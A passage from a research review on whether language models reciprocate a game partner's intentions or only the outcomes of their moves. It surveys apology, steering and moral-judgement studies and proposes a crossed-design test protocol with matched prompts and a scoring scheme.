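| Model | Defector apologised? | Defector cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
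|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | yes | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so there were too few defections without an apology to compare. Claude's victims forgave much more often after an apology, but the models chose when to apologise, so whatever led the defector to apologise may also have made the victim more cooperative. Some apologies included a promise to cooperate in the next round. A victim that believed the promise could have forgiven with its future penalties in mind, without reconsidering what the defector had intended.

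Even so, these victims often forgave a deliberate defection, while most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested never did. The newer models may be more lenient, or the messages or different payoffs may have led them to forgive more often. Researchers who test whether a recent model responds to intentions therefore can't assume that its baseline forgiveness rate is near zero.

The models also differed in whether they apologised only for harm they had caused. When they knew about an earlier round, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised over 95 percentage points more often after exploiting their partner than after their partner had exploited them. For Claude, the difference was 14 points. Mistral apologised 11 points more often when it was the victim. In 30 trials without an earlier round, Mistral had cooperated and its opponent had defected. Both players apologised every time, and then both defected.

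In a second experiment, a player that apologised could also take over part of its partner's penalty. When only one player defected, it received a penalty of 0 and its partner received 10.

| Model | Trials in which the defector paid | Average payment | Victims that cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 6 of 14 |
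| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

A payment may show regret, but it also changes the outcome. After a payment of 5, both players have a penalty of 5, so an agent that dislikes only unequal payoffs has no reason left to punish. The perfect record of GPT-5.5 and Gemini is therefore equally consistent with outcome-based reciprocity and with a response to the defector's goodwill. With Claude, mutual cooperation was less common after a paid apology (3 of 14) than after an unpaid one (9 of 16), though these numbers are small.

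Some of the models' own defections may have been mistakes. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate with OptionA", although Option A was defection, and both then defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution that selected examples can't show how common such confusion is. Still, language models can evidently defect while meaning to cooperate, even when no software flips their moves, and a partner that sees only the move would take it for hostility.

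An apology can also be a move in the game. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents play a Cournot game, in which two firms decide how much to produce and each unit earns less as total output rises. Two selfish firms would each produce 5 units, but both earn more if each produces 3.75. In round 6, after the agents had settled on 3.75, the researchers' software raised one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable selfish reply to 3.75. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. The software then cut the first firm's output to 2.5, which the researchers call an apology, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

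The software imposed the higher output, so the betrayal was in effect an accidental defection, but the agent could not have known this. Its return to cooperation doesn't show which rule it followed, because an imitator, an outcome-based agent and an intention-based agent would all have responded well to the cut to 2.5, a cooperative move that raised the agent's earnings and seemed to signal good intentions. In their other game, the researchers instructed agents in the prompt to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them, so an agent there would forgive because it had been told to.

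### Making a model more forgiving

Researchers can also try to make a model more forgiving without changing its prompt. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, recorded these while Alibaba's small model Qwen 2.5-7B gave forgiving and unforgiving answers to the same questions. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction, *x*, associated with forgiveness. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations *a* as it wrote:

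new activation = a + βx

A positive β (beta) should make the model more forgiving. Sun and Zhang tried values from −3 to 3 in several games, including a trust game in which the partner had already betrayed the model. In every game, another language model rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving as β rose. But Qwen's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, in a game with costly punishment and in one where it could choose its partner. In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended cautiously sending around $30. Without steering, its answers more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties and stressed what it could gain by investing.

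A model's forgiving language is therefore poor evidence of how it will play, as Mistral's apologies also suggest. Sun and Zhang defined forgiveness as giving second chances and restoring broken trust, which assumes that the partner did something wrong. Even if steering had changed the model's choices as intended, the experiment would have tested forgiveness in general. To test whether the model forgives because of a partner's intent, they would have had to compare how steering changed its responses to deliberate and accidental betrayals.

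### What the models knew about the defection

For each experiment, the table lists what caused the defection and what information about the cause was available to the model or to the code it had written.

| Experiment | Source of the defection | Information about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues, first version | scripted partner | none |
| Akata and colleagues, added sentence | scripted partner | partner sometimes makes mistakes |
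| Pal and colleagues | stated in the prompt | partner chose it |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | program, random player or another model | none |
| Willis and colleagues | deliberate move or 10% error | none about any particular move |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | stated in the prompt | partner chose it and may have apologised |
| Yao and colleagues | software replaced the partner's move | none |
| Sun and Zhang | stated in the prompt | earlier betrayal or other wrong |

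None of these experiments uses a crossed design. All four combinations of intention and outcome occur in Willis and colleagues' matches, but the strategies could not distinguish them. Akata and colleagues came closest to testing a response to intent, because they gave GPT-4 a reason to suspect an accident. Pal and colleagues' method would be easier to turn into a full test, because their prompts already cover every possible result of a round and would only need to add what the partner had meant to do.

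That addition would create the two missing cases, accidental defection and accidental cooperation. None of these experiments told a model that its partner had tried to defect and failed, the case needed to rule out simple leniency.

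## How language models respond to a partner's options, identity and intent

Even without accidental moves, researchers can test whether a language model responds to more than a move's outcome. They can keep the move the same and change what else the partner could have done, as in the experiments on people, or change who the partner is. They can also ask the model directly whether somebody meant to cause harm. Most of the evidence from such tests comes from studies with other aims.

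### What the partner gave up

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, gave GPT-4 two-player games that economists had used with people. To measure reciprocity, they compared games in sets of three. Player B faces the same choice in all three games, which differ only in what player A gave up.

In an invented example of such a set, B can either take 5 points and leave A 5, or take 6 and leave A 2. The last column shows A's kindness by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's midpoint formula, assuming A expected the even split.

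| What A gave up to let B choose | A's kindness |
|---|---|
| nothing, because A had no move | 0 |
| 7 for A and 0 for B | +2.5 |
| 2 for A and 8 for B | −1.5 |

A player who cares only about payoffs would choose the same split every time, while one who reciprocates intentions should be more generous in the second game than in the third. Leng and Yuan's measure is therefore a restricted-choice test, although they didn't present it as one.

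GPT-4 was less likely than people usually are to reward a helpful A, but it retaliated strongly when A's choice seemed harmful or uncooperative. This is some evidence that GPT-4 was not responding to payoffs alone in 2023. As in the experiments on people, the contrast between the numbers could also have affected its choice, whether or not it considered why A made its choice.

Leng and Yuan also modelled GPT-4's choices with a formula based on the work of Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. With *x* for B's payoff and *y* for A's, B's utility is

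U = (1 − w) · x + w · y

The weight *w* equals ρ when B is ahead of A and σ when B is behind. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in Falk and Fischbacher's theory.) In the example, the even split is worth 5 to B and the other split is worth 6 − 4ρ, so B chooses the even split if ρ is above 1/4. That threshold is the same in all three games because the formula leaves out what A gave up. The two weights can show how much a model cares about the other player's payoff, but testing for reciprocity requires comparing the model's choices between games.

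Those choice rates are not entirely reliable. For one game, the paper's text gives a rate of about 20%, but its table implies 46.7%. As in Akata and colleagues' experiment, repeated runs also add little information, because GPT-4 gave its most likely answer nearly every time.

A later version of the paper covers eight models, including GPT-4 and several of Meta's LLaMA models. It measures how much more likely a model is to choose the option that is better for the other player after learning that that player behaved well rather than badly. All the models except the small Mistral 7B reciprocated. The effect was largest in OpenAI's two models and was up to 20 percentage points in the LLaMA models and Mixtral. But this measure doesn't include a neutral condition, so it can't show whether the models still reward good behaviour less readily than they punish bad behaviour.

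Several of these models responded about as strongly when the other player had helped or mistreated a third party as when it had done so to the model itself. Levine's theory, in which a move is evidence of the player's character, can explain this, but gratitude can't, because the player had done nothing for the model. A model might also be nicer to anyone the prompt describes favourably. Either explanation could also account for much of the response to direct help.

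*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) provides more recent evidence of weak reciprocity. Two players each chose a position on a nine-step scale of risk and reward, and their results depended on the average of the two positions. When a partner moved towards them, people tended to move closer in return (a coefficient of −0.147, where a negative value means reciprocity). For language-model agents the coefficient was −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. The agents still adjusted towards a distant partner, so they could reach a compromise without reciprocating concessions. This experiment doesn't separate intention from outcome, because a partner who moves closer also changes the shared result.

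No published study seems to have given language models the mini-ultimatum games, in which people refused the same 8/2 offer far more often when the proposer could have offered an even split instead. There is reason to suspect that some models would refuse it whatever else the proposer could have offered. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models, and 1,017 people watch a player divide 30 points with somebody else. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to nothing by giving up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the trial.

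People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped between a 15/15 split and a 16/14 split and then stayed high, and the cost generally affected them less. This resembles a fixed rule of punishing any unequal split, regardless of the divider's alternatives. But every split in the experiment was deliberate, so we don't know whether the models would have spared someone who had no choice.

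Results from one model may also not apply to another. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, models that reason at length before answering cooperated and enforced norms less than models that don't. Liu and colleagues found that the two reasoning models they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the cost of punishing than the other two models. GPT-4's choices from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would treat a partner who gave something up.

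### Human and AI proposers

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied who makes the offer in an ultimatum game. They asked six models for the lowest share of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 that the responder should accept. The proposer was either a person or another AI model, and the model being tested either played for itself or advised a person. They drew 50 answers for each combination and kept the valid ones.

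The table shows each model's average minimum share, and then how many percentage points it rose or fell when the proposer was a person instead of an AI. The regression gives no separate figures for DeepSeek.

| Model | Average minimum | Effect of a human proposer | When playing for itself | When advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 16.5% | +6.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | 11.8% | −2.8 | −9.8 | +7.8 |
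| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36.3% | +12.8 | +43.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.0% | −14.9 | −25.0 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | +1.7 | +0.3 | +3.9 |

The proposer's identity had no consistent effect across models. When the two Llama models played for themselves, the smaller one demanded far more from a person than from an AI, while the larger one demanded far less. When they advised a person, the proposer's identity barely affected either model. GPT-5 mini accepted almost any offer, whoever made it, as a purely selfish responder would.

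Whether Llama 3.3 sets a higher minimum for offers from an AI or from a person depends on the amount of money at stake. When it played for itself with $10 at stake, the regression implies a minimum of about 2% from an AI proposer and 7% from a person. With $1,000 at stake, the minimum is about 36% from an AI and 1% from a person. A general belief that machines have no intentions, or worse ones, would not produce this reversal.

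The AI proposer in these prompts chooses the split and receives whatever the responder doesn't get, so it can offer less to keep more, or offer more to avoid a refusal. A responder can therefore think its offer greedy in much the same way as a person's. The dice in the moonlighting game remove both motives, because a die has no stake in the split and can't anticipate a refusal.

Replacing the person with an AI also changes who gets the money. A responder that dislikes earning less than another person but doesn't care how much a machine earns will demand more from a human proposer than from an AI, even if it ignores intentions. A responder that likes to see people earn money may demand less from a human proposer, also because of outcomes alone. The moonlighting experiment avoided this problem because player A received the payoff whether A or the dice chose the move.

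Identity can influence a model even when both players are supposed to be people. In the later version of their paper, Leng and Yuan told models whether the other player belonged to their group. Sharing a group made GPT-4 and the largest LLaMA 3 model put more weight on the players' total payoff and less on their own, although the other player's intentions had not changed.

Models also made offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, and these show how hard it can be to read another model's intentions. On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% and Llama 3.2 offered 67.9%. The models' explanations often presented a generous offer as a way to avoid refusal. In one, Mistral recommended giving an AI $9 out of $10 so as not to end up with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig's revised abstract also attributes the very generous offers to the risk of refusal. If that is right, a responder that rewards such an offer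 as a kindness has misread the proposer's intention. The researchers warn, however, that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of how it reached its decision.

### Judging whether someone meant harm

An agent that reciprocates intentions has to recognise them, and moral stories can test this without a game. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. Some stories varied whether a person was aware of what they were doing, or whether they caused harm as a means to an end or as a side effect. Models could answer yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4 gave the majority answer, or "ambiguous" when people had no majority view, on 43% of the questions about causes and 42% of the questions about what was morally permissible. Larger models tended to agree with people more, but the factors still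 affected models' answers differently from people's. These early results don't establish how well current models do.

People call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, a pattern known as the *Knobe effect*. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for it in small versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used 80 stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10, and the researchers subtracted the average rating for helpful effects from the average for harmful ones.

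Models that had only learned to predict text rated both kinds of side effect as similarly intentional. After further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences, all three models rated harmful effects as more intentional, and Gemma showed the largest difference. The researchers then ran the same story through both versions of a model. Copying the internal activations at a single critical layer from the earlier version into the later one was enough to remove the difference.

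The Knobe effect matters for an intention test because it makes a model's judgment of intention depend on the outcome. If a model sees an accidental defection as partly deliberate because it did harm, it may retaliate against the bad intent it perceives, and its moves alone would make it look like it reciprocates outcomes. But the people in these stories know what will happen and go ahead anyway, whereas a partner doesn't know that an error will reverse their move. The effect may well be weaker, or absent, when the prompt states that the partner meant to cooperate.

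### Blame without consequences

Even a model that judges people much as humans do may not act on its judgement. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney transplant. One has no history of harmful behaviour, while the other has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. Seven of the models answered both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations.

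The models rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.42 for people in an earlier study. Most people would give the kidney to the first patient. The models usually chose to allocate it at random, and their responses described deciding based on past behaviour as unfair. Extended reasoning brought most model families' judgements of responsibility closer to people's, but it did not bring their decisions closer and may have moved them further away.

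The researchers also varied what the patient had known about the health risks while keeping the behaviour the same. All the models responded more strongly to this than people did, and attributed much less responsibility to patients who had not known. The comparison is relevant to intentions because the patient's state of mind changes while the harm stays the same.

However, a patient can be responsible for an illness without intending to cause it, as when a heavy drinker loses a kidney. The patient has also done nothing to the model, so the model's refusal to penalise the patient is little evidence of whether it would retaliate against a partner. The gap between judgement and action may also reflect a consistent moral position, that blame should not decide who gets medical care, rather than a failure to connect the two.

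Models do act on blame in some settings. In the punishment game, they paid to punish even slightly unequal splits, and did so more often than people. The contrast with the clinic study may come partly from the two studies using mostly different models, but the setting probably matters too. A model may have learned that doctors should treat patients regardless of fault and that players in economic experiments punish unfairness. If so, neither result would predict how it treats a partner who defects by accident.

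### Connecting judgement to play

A model can judge a partner's intent correctly without acting on it, so a correct judgement doesn't establish intention-based reciprocity. For example, a model might read about an accidental defection, answer that the partner meant to cooperate, and then defect. It may be selfish, or it may be responding to the points it lost. People also sometimes disregard intent they have understood. In Cushman and colleagues' three-dice game, at least 9 of the 11 people who responded only to the result must have understood the choice of die and ignored it.

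Intention-based moves also do not show that a model judges intentions well, because a model that merely copies the intention stated in the prompt may be unable to tell deliberate harm from accidental harm in a new story. A model could even show both good judgement and intention-based moves for unrelated reasons.

To connect a model's judgements with its moves, researchers would at least need both for the same case. Asking for both in one conversation is risky, because the first answer may change the second. Liu and colleagues found that both people and models punished more in the punishment game when asked to report their emotions. Asking about the partner's intentions might likewise cause those intentions to affect a model's move when they otherwise would not. Collecting judgements and moves in separate conversations avoids this problem, but shows only whether they agree on average.

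The reasoning a model writes before it moves gives a closer link between its judgement and its move. Leng and Yuan gave models the same prompt many times, with settings that let the answers vary, and had another language model label each sentence of the reasoning with the value it expressed, such as fairness or self-interest. They then estimated how much more likely a choice became when a given value appeared in the reasoning, comparing only answers to the same prompt. If a partner's intended move is hidden, the same method would compare runs in which the model calls a defection accidental with runs in which it calls it deliberate. If the model forgives more often when it calls the defection accidental, its judgement and its move are at least related.

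Leng and Yuan argue that the relationship between a model's reasoning and its move is causal, because the prompt is identical and the reasoning varies only by chance. That conclusion is too strong if the model already leans towards a move when it starts writing. A model inclined to forgive might call a partner's defection an accident to justify its choice, which would produce the same statistics.

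Researchers could get stronger evidence by directly changing a model's judgement of intent, as Raimondi and colleagues' method does for ratings of intentionality. The same models could also play a game in which they have to infer the intention behind a harmful move. If replacing the activations at one layer made a model rate the move as less intentional and also retaliate less, the two responses would probably share a cause. Because the replacement could also make the model milder in general, researchers would need to check that the model still responded the same way to openly deliberate defections. If the ratings changed but the moves did not, the model would probably be choosing its moves without using the judgement it gives when asked.

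## Designing and scoring an intention test for language models

To test whether a language model responds to intentions, researchers need to include a partner who tries to defect and fails, a case missing from the experiments so far. They have to wait for an error to produce this case with people, but can write it into a language model's prompt. Ufeoshi and colleagues used this approach in their apology experiments, specifying the result of the previous round and treating each scenario as a separate case. In an intention test, researchers also specify what the partner meant to do and control for other reasons that information might change the model's move.

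### A complete protocol

The model and another player start with 10 points each. The other player moves first and picks K or R. If they pick K, they lose 2 points and the model gains 6, while R changes nothing. The model then picks W, which takes 2 points from it and gives the other player 6, or H, which changes nothing. K and W therefore count as cooperation, and R and H as defection. If both players cooperate, each ends with 14 points, and if both defect, each ends with 10. If only one cooperates, that player ends with 8 and the other with 16. These payoffs make the game a sequential prisoner's dilemma.

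With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates gives up 2 points if its partner has cooperated and 1 point if not, so the outcome also changes how much the agent gives up. In this test, cooperating always means giving up 2 points.

The protocol has eight conditions. In some, the other player has an option T in place of K. T takes 6 points from the model and gives the other player 2.

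| Condition | Other player's options | What happened | Move that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | K or R | player picked K, computer kept it | K |
| CD | K or R | player picked K, computer switched it | R |
| DC | K or R | player picked R, computer switched it | K |
| DD | K or R | player picked R, computer kept it | R |
| Drawn K | K or R | computer drew K | K |
| Drawn R | K or R | computer drew R | R |
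| R over T | R or T | player picked R, computer kept it | R |
| Drawn R over T | R or T | computer drew R | R |

When the other player picks, the computer switches the pick one time in eight. When the computer draws, both options are equally likely and the other player has no influence. In all five conditions where R took effect, each player has 10 points. In all three where K took effect, the model has 16 and the other player has 8. An agent that responds only to outcomes should therefore treat the five R conditions alike and the three K conditions alike.

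The R over T condition is the restricted choice. If the other player expected the same reply either way, the midpoint formula, allowing for errors, gives R a kindness of −2.25 when the alternative was K and +2.25 when it was T. Falk and Fischbacher's formula gives 0 in both cases because R leaves the players equal. A version in which the other player starts 8 points ahead can test their theory too, since K would then have made the players equal.

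In the one-shot version, the model plays the other player only once. In the repeated version, both players choose their moves at the same time. The prompt lists three rounds in which both cooperated, then a fourth in which the model cooperated and the other player's move came about in one of the eight ways. The prompt also says that each round has a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, and the model then chooses its move for round five. Its own earlier moves are the same in every condition, so a habit of repeating them can't create a difference between conditions.

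A selfish player can have good reason to respond to a partner's intentions in repeated play, so a third version keeps the four rounds of history but announces that the next pick is the last. If the model responds to intentions only when more rounds will follow, it is probably protecting its own points.

Each conversation should contain a single condition. A model that sees several may conclude that the difference between them ought to matter, as people may have done in the mini-ultimatum games. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also found that putting 25 spending decisions into one prompt made the choices of two small models less consistent but didn't affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

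### Two matched prompts

This is a one-shot prompt for an accidental defection (CD):

> You and another player each have 10 points. The other player went first and picked K or R. K takes 2 points from that player and gives you 6. R changes nothing. Whichever option that player picks, a computer has a one in eight chance of switching it to the other. The other player knew this. The other player picked K, and the computer switched the pick to R. You both still have 10 points. Now pick W or H. W takes 2 points from you and gives the other player 6. H changes nothing. The computer will not change your pick. You will not meet this player again. Answer with one letter.

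This is the matching prompt for a deliberate defection (DD):

> You and another player each have 10 points. The other player went first and picked K or R. K takes 2 points from that player and gives you 6. R changes nothing. A computer switches that player's pick to the other option one time in eight. The other player knew this and picked R. The computer kept the pick, so you both still have 10 points. Now pick W or H. W takes 2 points from you and gives the other player 6. H changes nothing. The computer will not change your pick. You will not meet this player again. Answer with one letter.

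The two prompts differ in only two words, and neither names the game or uses words like "cooperate", "betray" or "mistake". *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar precautions, leaving out the game's name and having the model answer with a letter for blue or yellow.

A model can favor one answer letter over another even when both are neutral. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. GPT-4o mini answered "Yes" even when he reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". In an intention test, half of the prompts in each condition should therefore swap the letters' meanings, and half should list the options in the opposite order. A model that always chooses W will then cooperate in half of the trials in every condition.

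Comprehension questions check whether the model has understood the prompt. For example, they can test whether it knows which option the other player picked, which option took effect, how many points it would lose by choosing W, and whether the other player could have left it with more. Nearly all of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed left out such questions, probably because the tasks seemed simple. But models do misunderstand such tasks. Claude, for instance, proposed cooperating by choosing the option that was defection.

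Asking the model about the other player's pick just before it moves could draw its attention to that pick. Researchers can avoid this by asking fresh copies of the model that read the same prompt. They then can't use the answers to drop individual trials, but they can use them to find any wording that the model often misunderstands, and should rewrite it before collecting any moves.

### Copying the stated intention

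Both prompts include the other player's choice. A model that copies that choice, for example by giving points after reading that the other player "picked the option that gives points", will answer C, C, D, D in the four crossed conditions, as an intention-based reciprocator would. Using different letters for the two players' options stops the model from copying the letter but not the choice.

The restricted choice is a better control. In both DD and R over T, the other player picks R and R takes effect, so an agent that copies either the intended or the realised move will respond to both in the same way. To respond differently, a model has to take into account what the other player turned down.

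The conditions in which a computer draws R check for a contrast effect, since keeping 10 points looks better next to losing 6 than next to gaining 6. If the model's answer changes as much between the two lists when a computer draws R as when the player chooses it, the player's choice made no difference.

If a model responds to the other player's stated choice but not to the alternatives that player had, it may be copying the choice, or it may not have worked out what the alternatives implied. The comprehension question about whether the other player could have left the model with more points helps to separate these explanations.

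### Words that invite forgiveness

Telling a model that a defection was an accident may make it more forgiving only because accidents and forgiveness often occur together in text. *Representation Without Control* (2026) raises the same problem about another effect, in which people's choices depend on whether a gain or loss has been realised. A model can identify this only from the wording, so one that reacts to surface features could show the effect without representing the distinction. Wording can greatly affect a model's answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it.

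The crossed design removes part of this problem. "Switched" appears in CD and DC, and "kept" in CC and DD. If "switched" raised cooperation equally in CD and DC, the increases would cancel out when the researchers compare good intentions with bad, because one of those conditions has a good intention and the other a bad one.

If the word "accident" made the model more forgiving only after a defection, its effects would not cancel out. It would raise cooperation in CD alone and make the model look more responsive to intentions than it is. Researchers can check for this by adding an irrelevant accident to the description of the deliberate defection (DD), such as "By accident, the computer also saved the wrong start time for this game." Suppose the model cooperates 10% of the time in DD and 80% in CD. If the added sentence raises the DD rate to 15%, the word explains little of the difference.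 If it raises the rate to 60%, the word could explain most of it.

Models can also infer more from a condition than the researchers intended. Lin gives the example of a model that is told a product costs $8 instead of $5 and infers that the whole market has changed. In an intention test, a model might take a switched pick as a sign that its own pick could fail too, so the prompts rule that out. In the restricted condition, the prompt should also state that a computer drew up the list of options, or the model may credit or blame the other player for the list.

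### Models that recognise the experiment

A model that has read about these games may respond as it expects people to respond. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, September 2026 version) reports that six recent models could tell what an experiment was about from its instructions alone in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 77% for studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust, and about 95% for ultimatum games and similar bargaining. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot, so recognition may be getting more common as models improve.

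New payoffs and a new story make the game harder to recognise. For example, the players could run neighbouring greenhouses, where K opens a valve to send water next door and a faulty controller sometimes reverses the setting. But Han and colleagues found that payoff size affects how much models cooperate, and the story may too. Researchers should therefore use each new version in all eight conditions and compare the differences between conditions, not the overall level of cooperation.

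Capable models may recognise what a disguised prompt is testing. Researchers can measure how often this happens by showing each prompt to new instances of the model and asking what it is testing. If the model responds to intentions about as strongly in the versions it rarely recognises as in those it usually recognises, recognition is unlikely to explain the result.

### Models that always defect

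If a model defects in every condition, the test cannot show whether it responds to intentions or only to outcomes. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, consistently defected, most often 100% of the time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a public goods game, where it mostly defected.

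The prompts in those experiments told each model to maximise its own points, and a model that follows this instruction has to defect in a one-shot game. An intention test should leave the instruction out, although some models will probably still defect.

Repeating a game helps, but it also gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. On a scale where universal defection is 0% and full cooperation is 100%, average payoffs in the *CoopEval* games rose from 7% to 59% when the same players met repeatedly. For most decisions, the models' written reasoning included their own gain as a justification.

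Researchers could also let the model reward the other player without giving up any of its own points. A selfish model would then have no reason to refuse. But people seem to give more weight to outcomes when responding doesn't reduce their own payoff, so this version may measure something different from one in which the model gives up points. Letting the model give any number of points from 0 to 6 would reveal small differences that a choice between two options hides. The answer format has to be the same in every condition, because Wang and colleagues found that replacing open answers with multiple-choice ones changed models' decisions in about half of the games they tested.

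Models that always cooperate cause the same difficulty. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 combinations of model and game. In 10 of them, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time however much history they could see. A short pilot with the CC and DD conditions identifies both kinds of model. If a model cooperates about equally often in both, there is little point in running the other six conditions.

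### Format, history and timing

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* measured how the presentation of a repeated prisoner's dilemma affects cooperation. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time if a paragraph described them as strategic players who wanted to maximise their payoff, but 23.0% of the time if a bulleted list described them that way. Different descriptions of the game changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, while different displays of the history changed it by only 6.2. How the history was displayed had no significant effect on any of the other three models.

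An intention test doesn't need to give the model a persona, so it can avoid the largest of these effects. Writing the other player's moves into the prompt probably also helps. With fixed opponents, changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points instead of 75, although DeepSeek-V3.2's shift was larger with fixed opponents than without them.

The amount of history a model sees can affect its cooperation far more than the format of that history. In *The Memory Curse*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last 2 rounds and 20.6% when it could see the last 80. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the visible history with invented cooperative rounds of the same length, so the drop was largely due to the history's content. The effect also depends on the model. *Nicer Than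 Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2 kept defecting when it could see 10 rounds but returned to full cooperation when it could see the whole game, while Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way however many rounds they saw. The repeated version of the intention test shows four rounds in every condition, so the length of the history can't create a difference between conditions. However, a result with four rounds may not hold with eighty.

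Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, recommend deciding which variations to try, and how to judge whether the finding holds across them, before looking at the results. One variation to avoid is the moralised description they tested, which called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" and raised cooperation. In an intention test, those labels would also signal to the model how to judge the other player.

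A model's answers to the same prompt can change over time. Himmelreich sent an identical question to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "Yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. A researcher who ran all the CD trials one week and all the DD trials the next could mistake a change like this for a response to intention. Running the CD and DD trials in random order prevents this.

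Refusals and unreadable answers need their own category. GPT-4o's low "Yes" rate came mostly from replies that gave no clear answer, which made up 69% of the total on the second date. Software that records such replies as defections could create a false effect if those replies are more common in some conditions. Researchers can calculate the results twice, counting every unclear reply first as cooperation and then as defection, to see whether the conclusion changes.

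### Scoring the four crossed conditions

Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time in CC, 80% in CD, 35% in DC and 10% in DD. All numbers in this example are invented.

The *intention effect* is how much more often the model cooperates when the other player meant to cooperate, averaged over the two outcomes. The difference is 95 − 35 = 60 points when cooperation took effect and 80 − 10 = 70 when defection did, so the intention effect is 65 points. The *outcome effect* is how much more often the model cooperates when cooperation took effect, averaged over the two intentions. The difference is 95 − 80 = 15 points when the other player meant to cooperate and 35 − 10 = 25 when they meant to defect, so the outcome effect is 20 points.

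The two effects always add up to the difference between CC and DD, which is 85 points here. Ordinary play measures only this sum, but the accidents in CD and DC make it possible to measure each effect separately.

A regression gives the same numbers. Let *I* be +½ if the other player meant to cooperate and −½ if not, and let *O* be +½ if cooperation took effect and −½ if not. Then

cooperation rate = 55 + 65 · I + 20 · O − 10 · I · O

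The constant, 55, is the average of the four rates. In CC, for example, the equation gives 55 + 32.5 + 10 − 2.5 = 95. The last coefficient, −10, is the *interaction*, which is the outcome effect after a good intention (15) minus the effect after a bad one (25).

Researchers need the interaction because very different rules can produce the same two main effects. A tolerant agent, which answers C, C, C, D, and a punitive agent, which answers C, D, D, D, both have intention and outcome effects of 50 points each, but their interactions are −100 and +100, respectively. An agent that follows the intention half the time and the outcome half the time also has two effects of 50 points, but its interaction is 0.

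A small interaction can come from the scale of measurement or the wording of the prompt. In the example, a good outcome raises cooperation by 25 points after a bad intention, but it can't do so after a good one, because the rate is already 80%. Yet a good outcome multiplies the odds of cooperation by nearly five in both cases, from 4 to 19 after a good intention and from 0.11 to 0.54 after a bad one. A regression on the logarithm of the odds would therefore find almost no interaction. A word like "switched" could also produce the interaction of −10 points, by raising cooperation by 5 points in both CD and DC.

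The other conditions help to interpret the intention effect. Suppose the model cooperates 40% of the time when the computer draws R, 80% in CD and 10% in DD. A good intention then raises cooperation by 40 points and a bad one lowers it by 30, so the model responds to both. Without the drawn condition, the whole 70-point difference between CD and DD could have been a response to bad intentions.

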